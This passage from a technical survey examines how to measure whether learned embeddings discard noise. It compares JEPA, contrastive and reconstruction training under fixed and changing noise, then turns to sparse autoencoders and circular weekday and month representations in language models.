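When an experimenter cannot generate the nuisance, Achille and Soatto suggest training a generator to produce images from the embedding and looking at what changes. In their test on face photographs, reconstructions made under tighter limits on information kept the facial features relevant to the task but had new backgrounds and hair styles. This method shows which visible features an embedding has dropped, but it gives no number, and static looks much the same whether it comes from the embedding or is newly generated.

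### The interventional robustness score

Averages can hide a rare noise pattern that changes an embedding drastically. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, therefore score the worst case. For a group of code dimensions, the factor it should follow and a nuisance it should ignore, the steps are:

1. Group the images by factor value and compute the mean embedding of each group.
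2. Within each group, divide the images by nuisance value and compute the mean embedding of each subgroup.
3. Find the subgroup whose mean is furthest from the group's mean, and record the distance.
4. Average these largest distances over the factor values, weighted by how often each value occurs.
5. Divide by the largest deviation from the overall mean when nothing is fixed, and subtract the result from 1.

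A score of 1 means that changing the nuisance never moves the embedding, and a score of 0 means that fixing the factor does not reduce how far the embedding moves. Computing time grows linearly with the number of images.

Suter and colleagues compared the score with older ones on five kinds of variational autoencoder. One code dimension ranked in the top 18% by DCI's modularity and the top third by a mutual-information score, but in the bottom 4% by robustness. It followed the object's size closely, but changing the object's position or orientation could also change its value a lot. The older scores compare a dimension with one factor at a time, so they missed the combined effect.

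The nuisance must take values that recur across the dataset, but static drawn fresh for each image never repeats. If the experimenter leaves the static out of the list of nuisances, the means in steps 1 and 2 average it away. For example, if a dimension equals the cosine plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging over 100 images reduces that standard deviation to 0.05. The dimension can then look robust even though its value for any single image may be far from the cosine.

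Listing each static field as its own nuisance value would make the score depend partly on the size of the dataset. Every subgroup would have one image, and the largest deviation grows with the number of images. For Gaussian noise, the largest deviation averages about 1.8 standard deviations among ten draws and about 3.4 among 1,000.

An experimenter who controls the generator can instead store, say, 100 static fields and combine each with all 360 angles, giving 36,000 images. The score then has a clear meaning, but it covers only those 100 fields, which must not have appeared in the encoder's training data.

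### Changing only the nuisance and watching the probe

For many uses, the amount of noise in an embedding matters less than whether that noise makes the factor of interest harder to predict. Plachouras and colleagues measure this directly by training a small probe to predict one factor from the frozen embedding, altering the inputs to change a different factor, and recording how much the probe's error increases.

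They did this for the hue, saturation and brightness of photographs. A vision transformer trained on labelled images and I-JEPA, a self-supervised model, showed large changes in error for most pairs of factors. DINO, another self-supervised model, did consistently well. The effect can be asymmetric: in SimCLR, changing the brightness disturbed predictions of saturation, but changing the saturation hardly affected predictions of brightness. Plachouras and colleagues call the measure practical but indirect.

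For the F, the equivalent is to train the cosine-and-sine probe at one noise strength and test it at others, or on a different kind of background. The cost is one trained probe and one extra set of embeddings per condition. Two corrections are necessary:

- Part of the increase is not the encoder's fault, because going from s = 0.5 to s = 1 doubles even the best possible error.
- A probe fitted at one noise level can fail at another because the embedding has shifted, even if the angle is still there. Training a second probe at the new level separates a shift from a loss. If the second probe does well, the embedding still contains the angle.

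*Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) turns a similar comparison into a ratio called probe retention, which is the accuracy of a linear classifier on noisy inputs divided by its accuracy on clean ones. It computes this ratio separately for each layer of a network, which can show where noise starts to reduce accuracy. However, a weak layer that is equally inaccurate on both kinds of input has perfect retention, so the two accuracies should appear next to the ratio.

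No version of this test measures how much noise an embedding retains. In the 66-dimensional example, a linear probe can ignore the 64 noise dimensions, so its performance can be unaffected even when the noise share is 94%.

Plachouras and colleagues also measure invariance without a probe, using the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and the altered input. They applied this to JPEG compression of images and reverberation in speech. Larger ResNets were less invariant to compression than smaller ones, while larger DINO models were more invariant.

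Adding a constant vector to every embedding can change their cosine similarity. Two noisy copies of the same F in the 66-dimensional example have a similarity of about 1/17, or 0.06. Adding the same vector of squared length 1,700 to every embedding raises this to 0.99 without changing the information they contain. Subtracting the average embedding before computing the similarity removes this effect, and the similarity between unrelated images gives a baseline.

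### Minimality in practice

Almudévar and Ortega compute minimality, the one score that fell in their test with added noise, as

minimality = I(Z;Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the binned dimension and Y is the factor. The denominator should be I(Z;X), the information the dimension has about the image, but a deterministic encoder leaves no uncertainty about Z once the image is known, so I(Z;X) equals the entropy H(Z). The calculation is cheap. In their timing tests it took less time than MIG or Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score.

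Almudévar and Ortega also trained 36 encoders on each of three standard datasets and compared how each score ranked them with how the interventional robustness score did. Minimality correlated strongly and positively with the interventional robustness score on every dataset, while most other scores had weak or negative correlations. The nuisances were other labelled factors, so these results are evidence about separating factors, not about incompressible noise.

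Binning a dimension's values can hide the noise it retains. If we divide the dimension that holds the angle plus the corner pixel into twenty bins, each bin is about 18 degrees wide. The pixel adds less than one degree, so it seldom moves a value into another bin, and the estimated minimality is about 99% when the true minimality is 51%.

Binning can also make a dimension appear to contain information it doesn't have. This error is negligible in Almudévar and Ortega's setup, which used 20 bins, 5,000 samples and factors with five levels. With 360 angles, 5,000 samples give only about 14 images per angle to spread over 20 bins. A dimension of pure noise then appears to contain about 1.1 bits of information about the angle, so its measured minimality is 0.25 instead of 0. Grouping the angles into 36 sectors reduces these values to about 0.1 bits and 0.02. Running a null encoder with the same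 settings measures this error.

The denominator of the companion score, sufficiency, is I(X;Y), the information the image has about the factor. Almudévar and Ortega replace this with H(Y), the factor's full entropy, which is correct only under the further assumption that the image determines the factor exactly. With noise of strength s = 1 on every pixel, the image has at most about 3.9 of the angle's 8.5 bits, so even a perfect embedding scores at most about 46%. Dividing by 3.9 instead of 8.5 corrects the score.

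Minimality does not use that assumption, but strong noise can lower it in another way. Suppose a dimension stores the most probable angle to the nearest degree. At s = 1 it has 8.5 bits of entropy but carries at most 3.9 bits of information about the true angle, so its minimality is at most 46%. The remaining bits describe errors that the noise caused. Rounding the estimate more coarsely would raise minimality but lose some information about the angle. On very noisy images, an encoder may therefore be unable to score well on both minimality and information about the angle, so the two scores are best reported together.

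### A protocol for the F

The order below puts the cheap tests that need few assumptions first.

1. Check that the background does not reveal the angle, and compute the smallest achievable angle error at each noise strength. Report both results.
2. Embed at least 1,000 clean images with eight noise draws each. Report the raw noise share, the share for each dimension that people will read, and the ideal encoder's share at that noise strength.
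3. Find the reproducible directions on half of these images and report the values of ρ on the other half. For an embedding with a clean cosine and sine, two values should be close to 1. Values for other factors, such as brightness, will also be high.
4. Train the angle probe at one noise strength. At every other strength, report the median error of that probe, the median error of a retrained probe and the smallest achievable error.
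5. Compute minimality and sufficiency for the dimensions assigned to the angle, treating the cosine and sine as one group. Report the number of bins, the number of angle sectors, the number of samples and the null encoder's scores. Divide sufficiency by the information the image actually contains.
6. If a comparison in bits is necessary and a record of the static exists, run the discriminator test with the true angle as an extra input. Report the estimate for each encoder together with the estimate for embeddings shuffled among images, which should be zero.
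7. Use a noise probe or the interventional robustness score only for nuisances with a few repeatable values, such as lighting or a fixed bank of backgrounds. Report the chance level for the probe and the number of nuisance values for the score.

Steps 2 to 5 need several runs with different random seeds, and each figure should include its spread across those runs. If the noise share is high but ρ is close to 1 in two directions that carry the angle, the encoder has kept the noise and separated it from the angle. If no direction has a high ρ and the retrained probe's error is well above the smallest achievable error, the encoder has probably lost the angle or stored it in a form that neither test can detect. A nonlinear probe is the next thing to try in that case.

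## Comparing training methods on noisy data

A low score on noisy data does not show that a training method produces a worse encoder, because the test may be flawed. The images may not contain the factor being measured, the embedding may be too small, the training settings may be badly tuned, or the probe may read the output of the wrong part of the model.

Experiments that control the noise help separate these causes. Most training methods compare two related inputs, such as two crops of a photograph or two frames of a video. The ranking of the methods depends heavily on whether both inputs contain the same noise.

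### What each training method rewards

Reconstruction trains an encoder to turn an image into a short embedding and a decoder to turn the embedding back into an image, minimizing the squared difference between the two images, summed over pixels. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides part of the image and rebuilds it from the rest, while a VAE adds randomness to the embedding and penalizes it for holding too much information. Training favors embeddings that keep whatever explains the most variance in the pixels. Storing one pixel of static therefore lowers the error by that pixel's variance, even if the pixel has no use.

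Contrastive learning has no decoder. It makes two altered versions, or views, of each image, for example by cropping it or hiding some pixels. The encoder learns to give similar embeddings to views of the same image and dissimilar embeddings to views of different images. This rewards the encoder for keeping what the two views share and other images lack. Static that appears in both views meets both conditions, since no two images have the same static.

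Latent prediction also compares embeddings. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a predictor takes the embedding of one input, such as a video frame, and forecasts the embedding of a related one, such as the next frame. Training favors embeddings that keep what the predictor can forecast. The encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every input the same embedding, a failure called collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) list the usual safeguards in *LeJEPA*. Some methods force the code dimensions to vary and be uncorrelated, some push different inputs apart, as in contrastive learning, and some take the targets from a separate teacher network. They argue that each has weaknesses, such as sensitivity to the data and settings.

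### The moving-dot experiment

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022), an early controlled comparison, used videos of a single blurred dot in a square. Each video had 17 frames of 28 by 28 pixels, and a known action moved the dot by up to 0.14 of the square's width between frames. The models trained on a million videos without labels. A linear probe then learned to predict the dot's position from 300,000 videos and was tested on another 10,000.

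The background behind the dot was either random pixel noise or a small photograph. It changed at every frame in some datasets and only between sequences in others. Sobal and colleagues trained two JEPAs, one with VICReg, which keeps the code dimensions varied and uncorrelated, and one with SimCLR's contrastive loss. They compared these with a reconstruction model, a supervised network and an untrained network.

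With changing noise, all the training methods worked. The JEPAs worked even with settings chosen on clean videos, but the reconstruction model did much worse until Sobal and colleagues retuned it. With fixed noise, both JEPAs failed on random pixels and on photographs, even after a search over 100 random settings for each noise type and level. Reconstruction worked as long as the brightest noise was at most 1.5 times as bright as the dot. A test with only one kind of noise would therefore have favoured latent prediction if the noise changed and reconstruction if it was fixed.

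#### Why copying fixed noise gives zero loss

Sobal and colleagues explain the failure by constructing a useless embedding that minimizes the VICReg loss:

1. The encoder copies background pixels into its code dimensions. The embedding has 512 dimensions and the image has 784 pixels, so there are enough pixels to fill it.
2. The background is the same in the next frame, so the embedding is the same too. A predictor that ignores the action and returns its input makes no error, and the prediction loss is zero.
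3. Different sequences have different backgrounds, so every dimension varies across the training batch. If the noise is strong enough, the penalty for low variance is zero.
4. The noise in one pixel is independent of the noise in the others, so the dimensions are uncorrelated and the penalty for correlation is zero.

The total loss is zero, so the encoder cannot lower it by adding the dot. The same embedding minimizes SimCLR's loss, which is lowest when paired embeddings coincide and all the embeddings spread evenly over a sphere. Normally distributed noise meets both conditions once the loss has scaled each embedding to length 1. This shows only that such a solution exists, but the experiment suggests that training finds a similar one.

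#### Three dots

In a second test, Sobal and colleagues removed the noise and used three dots in separate colour channels. Known actions moved one, unknown actions moved another, and the third stayed still. The table shows the probe's root-mean-square error in units of the square's width.

| Method | Dot with known actions | Dot with unknown actions | Still dot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |
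| Untrained network | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Supervised network | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The errors for the dot with unknown actions are large because the models see only the first frame and must forecast the other 16. Even the supervised network has an error of 0.180, which is the supervised ceiling for that dot. The ceiling for the dot with known actions is 0.010, so the JEPAs' errors there are failures of the methods. The VICReg model did worse than an untrained network on this dot, which suggests that training discarded information about it.

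The SimCLR model is harder to judge. Its error is the same for both moving dots and close to the lowest possible error for the unpredictable one. This is the expected result if the embeddings encode roughly where each dot started but not where the actions moved it. Of the 17 embeddings that the probe reads in each sequence, 16 are the predictor's forecasts, so the predictor, rather than the encoder, may have failed to track the dot. Probing the encoder's embedding of every frame would settle the question.

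### Why fixed noise leaves no room for the factor

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give a more general account. They prove that an ideally trained JEPA chooses features as a set. Among the sets S that exactly fill the embedding's capacity, it chooses the one with the largest

I(S now; S at the next step),

the mutual information between the features' present and next values.

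This explains why noise with many dimensions is especially harmful when it is fixed. Suppose the F turns by a random whole number of degrees between −10 and 10 at each frame, in front of static that never changes, and the embedding has room for 16.5 bits. The angle takes up 8.5 bits but gives only 4.1 bits of information about the next angle, because the random turn adds 4.4 bits of uncertainty. An embedding of the angle and one static pixel therefore scores 4.1 + 8 = 12.1 bits, while an embedding filled with static scores higher, at 16.5 bits. Static can fill any embedding of ordinary size, but a background of a single shade of grey supplies only 8 bits, so the embedding has to include the angle to reach its capacity.

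Levy and colleagues cite a similar 2026 finding by Enigma Team. Even a small added pattern took up most of the embedding when it stayed fixed within each sequence, but the encoder discarded it when the pattern changed at every observation.

However, noise that changes over time may help to predict something else in the scene. A traffic light that changes at random is unpredictable, but its colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will move. Levy and colleagues trained JEPAs whose embeddings were too small to hold every feature on simple image sequences. The more useful an unpredictable feature was for predicting the others, the easier it was to read from the embedding. A test of noise removal therefore needs noise that is independent of everything else in the scene.

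### When joint embedding beats reconstruction

Contrastive learning and latent prediction are both joint-embedding methods because their losses compare embeddings rather than pixels. In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use linear models to prove when this is an advantage.

In their setup, the useful signal occupies k directions in input space, and Gaussian noise occupies the rest. Each image has one draw of noise, which both of its views inherit. The augmentation, which randomly alters the image to produce the views, can add fresh noise of the same kind with α times the original standard deviation, and may also jitter the signal. The theorem gives the smallest α at which an encoder trained on unlimited noisy images matches one trained on clean images.

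The two methods rank directions differently. Let v be the variance of a direction across the images and a the variance that the augmentation adds to it. From the solutions that Van Assel and colleagues derive, the rankings work out as

- joint embedding: v / (v + a),
- reconstruction: v² / (v + a).

Joint embedding and reconstruction each keep the k directions with the highest scores. Joint embedding scores a direction by the share of its variance that does not come from the augmentation. Reconstruction multiplies this share by the variance itself, which favours strong noise.

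Let δ be the smallest value of v / (v + a) among the signal directions, and η² the smallest value of v² / (v + a). If the noise variance is above η²/δ in every noise direction, joint embedding needs less fresh noise in its augmentations than reconstruction does, and if it is below η²/δ in every noise direction, reconstruction needs less. The theorem does not cover the case where some noise directions are above the threshold and others below. If the augmentation jitters all signal directions equally, the threshold is the variance of the weakest signal direction.

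For example, suppose each signal direction has variance 1 and the augmentation adds 0.5 to it, so the threshold is 1.

| Noise variance | Joint embedding needs | Reconstruction needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | α above 0.71 | no fresh noise |
| 4 | α above 0.71 | α above 2.24 |

Joint embedding has the same requirement in both rows because the strength of the noise cancels out of its ranking. With no fresh noise, it fails at any noise strength, because the views share the noise exactly and the noise gets the highest possible value, 1. This is a linear version of the fixed-noise failure in the moving-dot experiment. Reconstruction still works with shared noise up to a variance of about 0.67. Supervised learning overcomes the noise for any α if it has enough labelled images.

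Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with corruptions of increasing severity. Under Gaussian noise, the accuracy of a linear probe fell from 61.6% to 44.8% for the MAE, compared with 67.6% to 59.0% for DINO and 67.2% to 56.4% for BYOL, which are both joint-embedding methods. Blurring and pixelation also reduced the MAE's accuracy the most.

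The results agree with the theorem, but part of the MAE's drop may be due to the linear probe. Van Assel and colleagues note that reconstruction methods typically need fine-tuning (further training on the task) before their features are useful. Testing with a nonlinear probe would show how much of the drop comes from the linear one.

### Two other linear analyses

In *The Power of Contrast for Feature Learning*, Ji, Deng and colleagues (2021) study noise that also affects the signal. Each input has d coordinates and is the sum of a signal confined to r directions and independent noise in every coordinate. A linear autoencoder of size r learns the r directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis (PCA) does. They measure the distance between the learned and true directions on a scale from 0 to √r, where √r means the learned directions miss the signal entirely.

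They prove that, when the noise is strong enough, the autoencoder's distance stays above a fixed fraction of √r however many inputs it sees. For contrastive learning, the distance is at most of the order of

r^(3/2) · (log d) / d + √(d·r/n),

where n is the number of inputs. Leaving out the unknown constant, this is about 0.06 for two signal directions, 1,024 coordinates and a million inputs, on a scale that goes up to 1.41.

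The contrastive method succeeds because its two views both contain part of the signal but have no noise in common. It randomly splits the coordinates of each input into two halves, one for each view. The noise is independent across coordinates, while the signal spreads over many of them. The autoencoder, which reconstructs each view separately, still fails with the same masking.

The proof also assumes that the noise is clearly stronger in some coordinates than in others. This assumption matters in practice, although Ji and colleagues call it a technical condition. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, it adds the same variance to every direction, so the signal directions still have the most variance and a linear autoencoder finds them with enough data. The result therefore does not apply to uniform static behind an F, though it may apply to a camera whose sensor is noisier in some places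 than in others.

Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, compare an MAE with a JEPA whose targets come from its own encoder. They use linear networks with several layers and treat each feature separately. A feature's regression coefficient, ρ, is the covariance between its values in the two inputs, divided by its variance in the first. If a feature has signal variance v and each input adds independent noise of variance m, then ρ = v/(v + m). Littwin and colleagues solve the training equations and find that the final weight on a feature in an encoder with L layers is

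- MAE: ρ^(L/(L+1)),
- JEPA: ρ^L.

With five layers, the MAE gives a feature with ρ = 0.9 a weight of 0.92 and a feature with ρ = 0.5 a weight of 0.56. The JEPA gives them weights of 0.59 and 0.03, so it almost removes the noisier feature. The JEPA suppresses this feature more strongly as the network gets deeper.

The two methods also learn features in different orders. In an experiment where the features with the highest covariance had the lowest ρ, the MAE learned the high-covariance features first and the JEPA learned the high-ρ features first. *CaMBRAIN* (2026), a study of models for brain recordings, restates the theory behind this. For two features with equal covariance but different ρ, the relative difference in learning time is of order ε^(1/L) for a JEPA and ε^((L−1)/L) for an MAE, where L is the number of layers and ε is the initial scale of the weights. With five layers and ε =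 0.001, these are about 0.25 and 0.004. The two models can therefore have learned different features if training stops early.

The training method that Littwin and colleagues analyse avoids only noise that differs between the two inputs. A fixed background has the same value in both, so its ρ is 1, the highest in the scene. The mechanism that removes changing noise therefore favours fixed noise. Their solution assumes linear networks, features that do not interact and specially chosen initial weights, although simulations with ordinary initial weights gave qualitatively similar results.

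### A clean dataset on which autoencoders fail

A method can also fail on data without any noise. Michlo, Klein and James (2023) built the XYSquares dataset to show this in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*. Each 64-by-64-pixel image contains a red, a green and a blue square, each 8 pixels wide. Each square can occupy any cell of an 8-by-8 grid. The six factors are the squares' horizontal and vertical positions, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 images.

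The grid cells in XYSquares do not overlap, so moving a square by one cell changes exactly as many pixel values as moving it by seven. All the images along a single factor are therefore equally far apart in pixel distance. Because a VAE's embeddings are partly random, its decoder sometimes reconstructs a different image with a nearby embedding. The error is smaller if the two images look alike, so training places similar images close together. This happens to put the values of each factor in order on datasets such as 3D Shapes, but pixel distance gives no such order on XYSquares.

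Michlo and colleagues trained a β-VAE and the Ada-GVAE, which also learns from pairs of images that share some factors. Both had very low MIG and DCI modularity scores even with their best settings. Reducing the spacing of the grid of square positions from 8 pixels towards 1, so that neighbouring positions overlapped, restored the scores. Adding a loss on blurred copies of the images, so that squares closer together had more similar pixels, also restored them.

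The VAEs may still encode the squares' positions despite these scores. Moving a square diagonally changes as many pixels as moving it horizontally, so the reconstruction loss doesn't favor horizontal and vertical axes over any other way of numbering the 64 cells. Both scores penalize those other numberings, so checking for the positions requires a nonlinear probe.

Static has a similar effect on the distances between single images. With noise of strength s = 1 on every pixel of a 32-by-32 image, the noise alone gives two random images an expected squared distance of about 2,048, which varies by about 90 from pair to pair. Turning the F upside down adds only 18. An autoencoder may still succeed, because training averages over many images and the 18 is systematic, but the pixel distances that helped VAEs on clean datasets are much less informative here.

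### The "TV-series" environment

The failures of reconstruction can also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, by Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko, re-examines these failures with a small simulation. The signal is four hidden numbers that rotate in pairs, shrink slightly and receive a small random push at each step. The distractor is another four numbers, each of which keeps 90% of its previous value and adds a random change. The model sees 20 fixed weighted sums of all eight numbers, plus a little measurement noise. The parameter σ controls the distractor's strength. Every embedding has four dimensions, and the score is the R² of a linear probe for the signal on later data.

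The initial results strongly favoured latent prediction. The JEPA's score stayed high at every noise level, while the VAE's fell to about zero. The researchers then looked for other explanations for the difference.

- The JEPA had learned to forecast the next step and the VAE had not. Adding a forecasting loss to the VAE raised its score under strong noise, but only to about 10–20%.
- Random, untrained projections of the input did better than both versions of the VAE. Training with the reconstruction loss had therefore steered the embedding away from the signal.
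- PCA showed where the signal had gone. Under strong noise, the first four components did about as badly as the VAE, but components five to eight contained the signal and beat the JEPA.

The reconstruction objective had favored the distractor over the signal, and the embedding was too small to hold both. Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder with a larger embedding and a learned gate that passes only four of the embedding's variables to a predictor. This autoencoder matched or beat the JEPA across the noise levels. It had some trouble when the distractor was absent, because the gate may select a variable that is always zero, since such a variable is perfectly predictable.

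Doubling the embedding from four dimensions to eight works here because the distractor has only four dimensions, so eight can hold both it and the signal. If the noise is strong and uneven in a thousand directions, the signal may come after hundreds of noise components, and the embedding would then need hundreds of extra dimensions to capture it.

The distractor is also partly predictable. It keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, so the previous step determines 81% of its variance. The JEPA did well because the signal was even more predictable. With a more persistent distractor, the ranking could reverse, as it did for fixed noise in the moving-dot experiment. The comparison doesn't test this because it varies the strength of the noise but not its persistence.

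### An encoder that keeps too little

An encoder can ignore a factor without collapsing. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, show this in a task that requires bringing a red ball to a target without hitting a white ball. The white ball bounces around by itself, and the red ball moves only when an action pushes it. They trained LeWorldModel, a JEPA that prevents collapse by pushing the distribution of its embeddings towards a bell curve in every direction.

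Zhu and colleagues encoded pairs of frames and compared the distance between the embeddings with the distance between each ball's positions in the two frames. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The embeddings were well spread out, so the encoder had not collapsed, but Zhu and colleagues call it "lazy". A planner that used the model to choose four actions in a row succeeded in 1.1% of trials.

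Adding a small network that had to recover the objects' positions from the embedding during training raised planning success to 92.4% and the correlation for the red ball to 0.43. This network learns from the true positions, so the comparison is between a method that uses labels and one that doesn't. The higher correlation shows that the encoder can represent the red ball, which rules out the architecture as the cause of the lower correlation without labels.

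It is less clear that the original embedding had lost the red ball's position. Both measurements depend on distances, because the planner chooses the actions whose predicted outcome lies closest to the embedding of the goal. Distances can miss a factor that a linear probe recovers perfectly, as in the embedding with 64 noise dimensions. In Zhu and colleagues' other tests, LeWorldModel's distance correlations were only 0.010 on a reaching task and 0.020 on a cube-moving task, yet planning succeeded in 84.8% and 66.4% of trials, respectively. A probe for the red ball's position would distinguish an encoder that discarded it from one that stored it in a few dimensions that contribute little to distances.

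### Which noise settings a comparison needs

Showing that one method handles noise better than another requires results for several kinds of noise, because changing any of the properties below can change the ranking.

| Setting | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| No noise | A failure caused by the clean images, as on XYSquares, looks like a failure to handle noise |
| Noise that differs between the two inputs | Nobody sees the main strength of joint embedding |
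| Noise that both inputs share, but that differs between images or sequences | Nobody sees the main weakness of joint embedding |
| For video, noise more persistent and less persistent than the factor | A JEPA may look robust only because the factor was the more predictable of the two |
| Noise weaker and stronger than the signal | Reconstruction looks too good or too bad |
| Noise of few and of many dimensions | A larger embedding seems to solve the problem |
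| Noise spread evenly and unevenly over the input | An autoencoder's success on even static may not carry over to real sensors |

Each method should get the same number of tuning runs and be tested at more than one embedding size. The report should say whether labels were used to choose the settings. In the three-dot test, Sobal and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest probe error, which is possible only when the true positions are known. The comparison should include the usual baselines, an untrained encoder and a supervised network. For models with a predictor, the probe should be applied separately to the encoder's output and the predictor's output.

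A reasonable minimum design uses two backgrounds, a single random shade of grey and static. Each background is either shared between the two views or different in each, and each version appears at three strengths. Adding a clean condition makes 13 datasets. Comparing three methods with five random seeds each then takes 195 training runs at a single embedding size. If that is too many, the two conditions most worth keeping are shared static and static that differs between views, at the same strength, because the methods are most likely to rank in opposite orders under them.

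## Testing pretrained networks whose factors are unknown

Most people who study an embedding use a network that someone else trained on web text or photographs, and nobody has a complete list of the factors behind those data. A score can show that a code dimension follows the sentiment of a sentence and not its tense, but it can't show that the dimension follows nothing else. Some scores can also rise by chance, because the embedding may have thousands of dimensions while researchers have only a few hundred labelled examples. Researchers also cannot redraw the noise, because a sentence from the web has no second copy with the same meaning and independently drawn wording.

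Researchers can still change one factor in the input and leave the rest alone. For image and speech networks, this might mean altering the hue of a photograph or the pitch of a recording, as Plachouras and colleagues did. To study how language models represent the days of the week, Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, and made seven versions of each that differed only in that last word. This is like drawing the F at several angles in front of the same static.

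In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the embeddings of the seven days of the week lie around a circle. Across different excerpts, the embeddings of a single day scattered around their average by 0.65 of the circle's radius, not much less than the distance of 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then subtracted from each embedding the average over the seven versions of its excerpt, one for each day, and the scatter fell to 0.23. So about seven-eighths of the variance came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together.

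### Testing for known concepts in language models

The simplest test for a concept in a language model is a probe, but a probe finds only what its labels describe. Reading the dimensions one by one does not work well either, because a single dimension often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing without labels. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a long list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

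x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is a fixed direction in the embedding, and b is a constant vector. The directions form the dictionary. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error and limits how many features are active. A Top-K autoencoder does this by keeping the K largest activities and setting the others to zero. A typical autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 9B has about 16,000 features, of which about 60 are active at a time.

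In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such features isolate concepts that the experimenter already knows. They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They ran the sentences through two open language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the embeddings. They compared these with the raw embeddings, an autoencoder with random weights, autoencoders trained on large collections of ordinary text, and supervised linear probes.

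The probes matched the concepts best, usually by a wide margin, unless two concepts had a correlation above 0.9 in the training data. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who already knows which concept to look for.

On the DCI scores, every kind of autoencoder did well on modularity, informativeness and explicitness but badly on compactness. A probe limited to a few features generally needed about ten to reach its best performance at predicting a concept. The high modularity is weaker evidence than it seems, because Joshi and colleagues found that having far more features than concepts, as the autoencoders do here, can inflate the score.

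Mueller and colleagues then steered the models by setting the feature most correlated with a concept to five times its highest normal activity. They let the model continue from the altered embedding and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts had changed. They define a feature's selectivity as its effect on its own concept divided by the sum of its effects on the values of all the other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlations in the training data. At 0.25, the side effects add up to about four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine other concept values, so they average roughly half the intended effect.

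The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. Each feature therefore changes several concepts by itself, despite its high modularity score, and the side effects do not come from interference between features. One explanation Mueller and colleagues consider is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output.

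*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a demanding null baseline, an autoencoder whose encoder or dictionary stays frozen at random values while the rest trains. With probes limited to five features, these autoencoders scored within 3–8% of fully trained ones, so a good probing score is little evidence that training found meaningful features.

### Circles for days and months

A search with sparse autoencoders turned up the weekday circle. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, were looking for concepts that need more than one direction. An autoencoder could represent a circle with two directions, but it would then need both for most points on the circle. The limit on active features makes it cheaper to learn many features that each cover a short arc, and neighbouring arcs have similar directions. The search therefore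 works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of dictionary directions, and group the similar ones.
2. Rebuild the embeddings using the features of one group at a time.
3. Plot the rebuilt embeddings along their main directions of variation. Score how far each plot is from splitting into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together.

Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century formed circles and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. Mistral 7B, another language model, also had circles for days and months.

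To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, although it has the circles too.

For the two better models, they fitted a probe that reads the cosine and sine of the day, which give its position on a circle, from the embedding of the day's name. They then moved the embedding to a different day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the embedding with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole layer from a prompt about the other day.

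The circle from the autoencoder search also worked, and it was more robust than the probe's. When both were fitted at layer 8 of Mistral, the autoencoder circle still changed the answers at layer 6, while the probe's had almost no effect there.

This intervention shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not that it calculates by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary base-10 addition instead. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied, from month questions into plain addition prompts, the part of the model's state that holds the answer, the model output the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100 in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. The same 28 neurons in layer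 18 do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. A circle for the answer appears only in layers 22 to 25.

Researchers also disagree about whether the points between two days mean anything. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along a curve fitted through the embeddings match distances between the model's outputs. Gupta and colleagues found such smooth behaviour only when they moved the embedding at layer 28, close to the output. At layer 2, the same steps around the circle had little effect near each day and a large effect between days.

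Engels and colleagues had seen "very early" and "very late" shift a weekday's embedding towards its neighbours, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues measured these shifts at no more than 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the embedding halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance off the circle, in the direction that separates early from late, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekdays take only seven values, so a continuous factor such as colour could behave differently.

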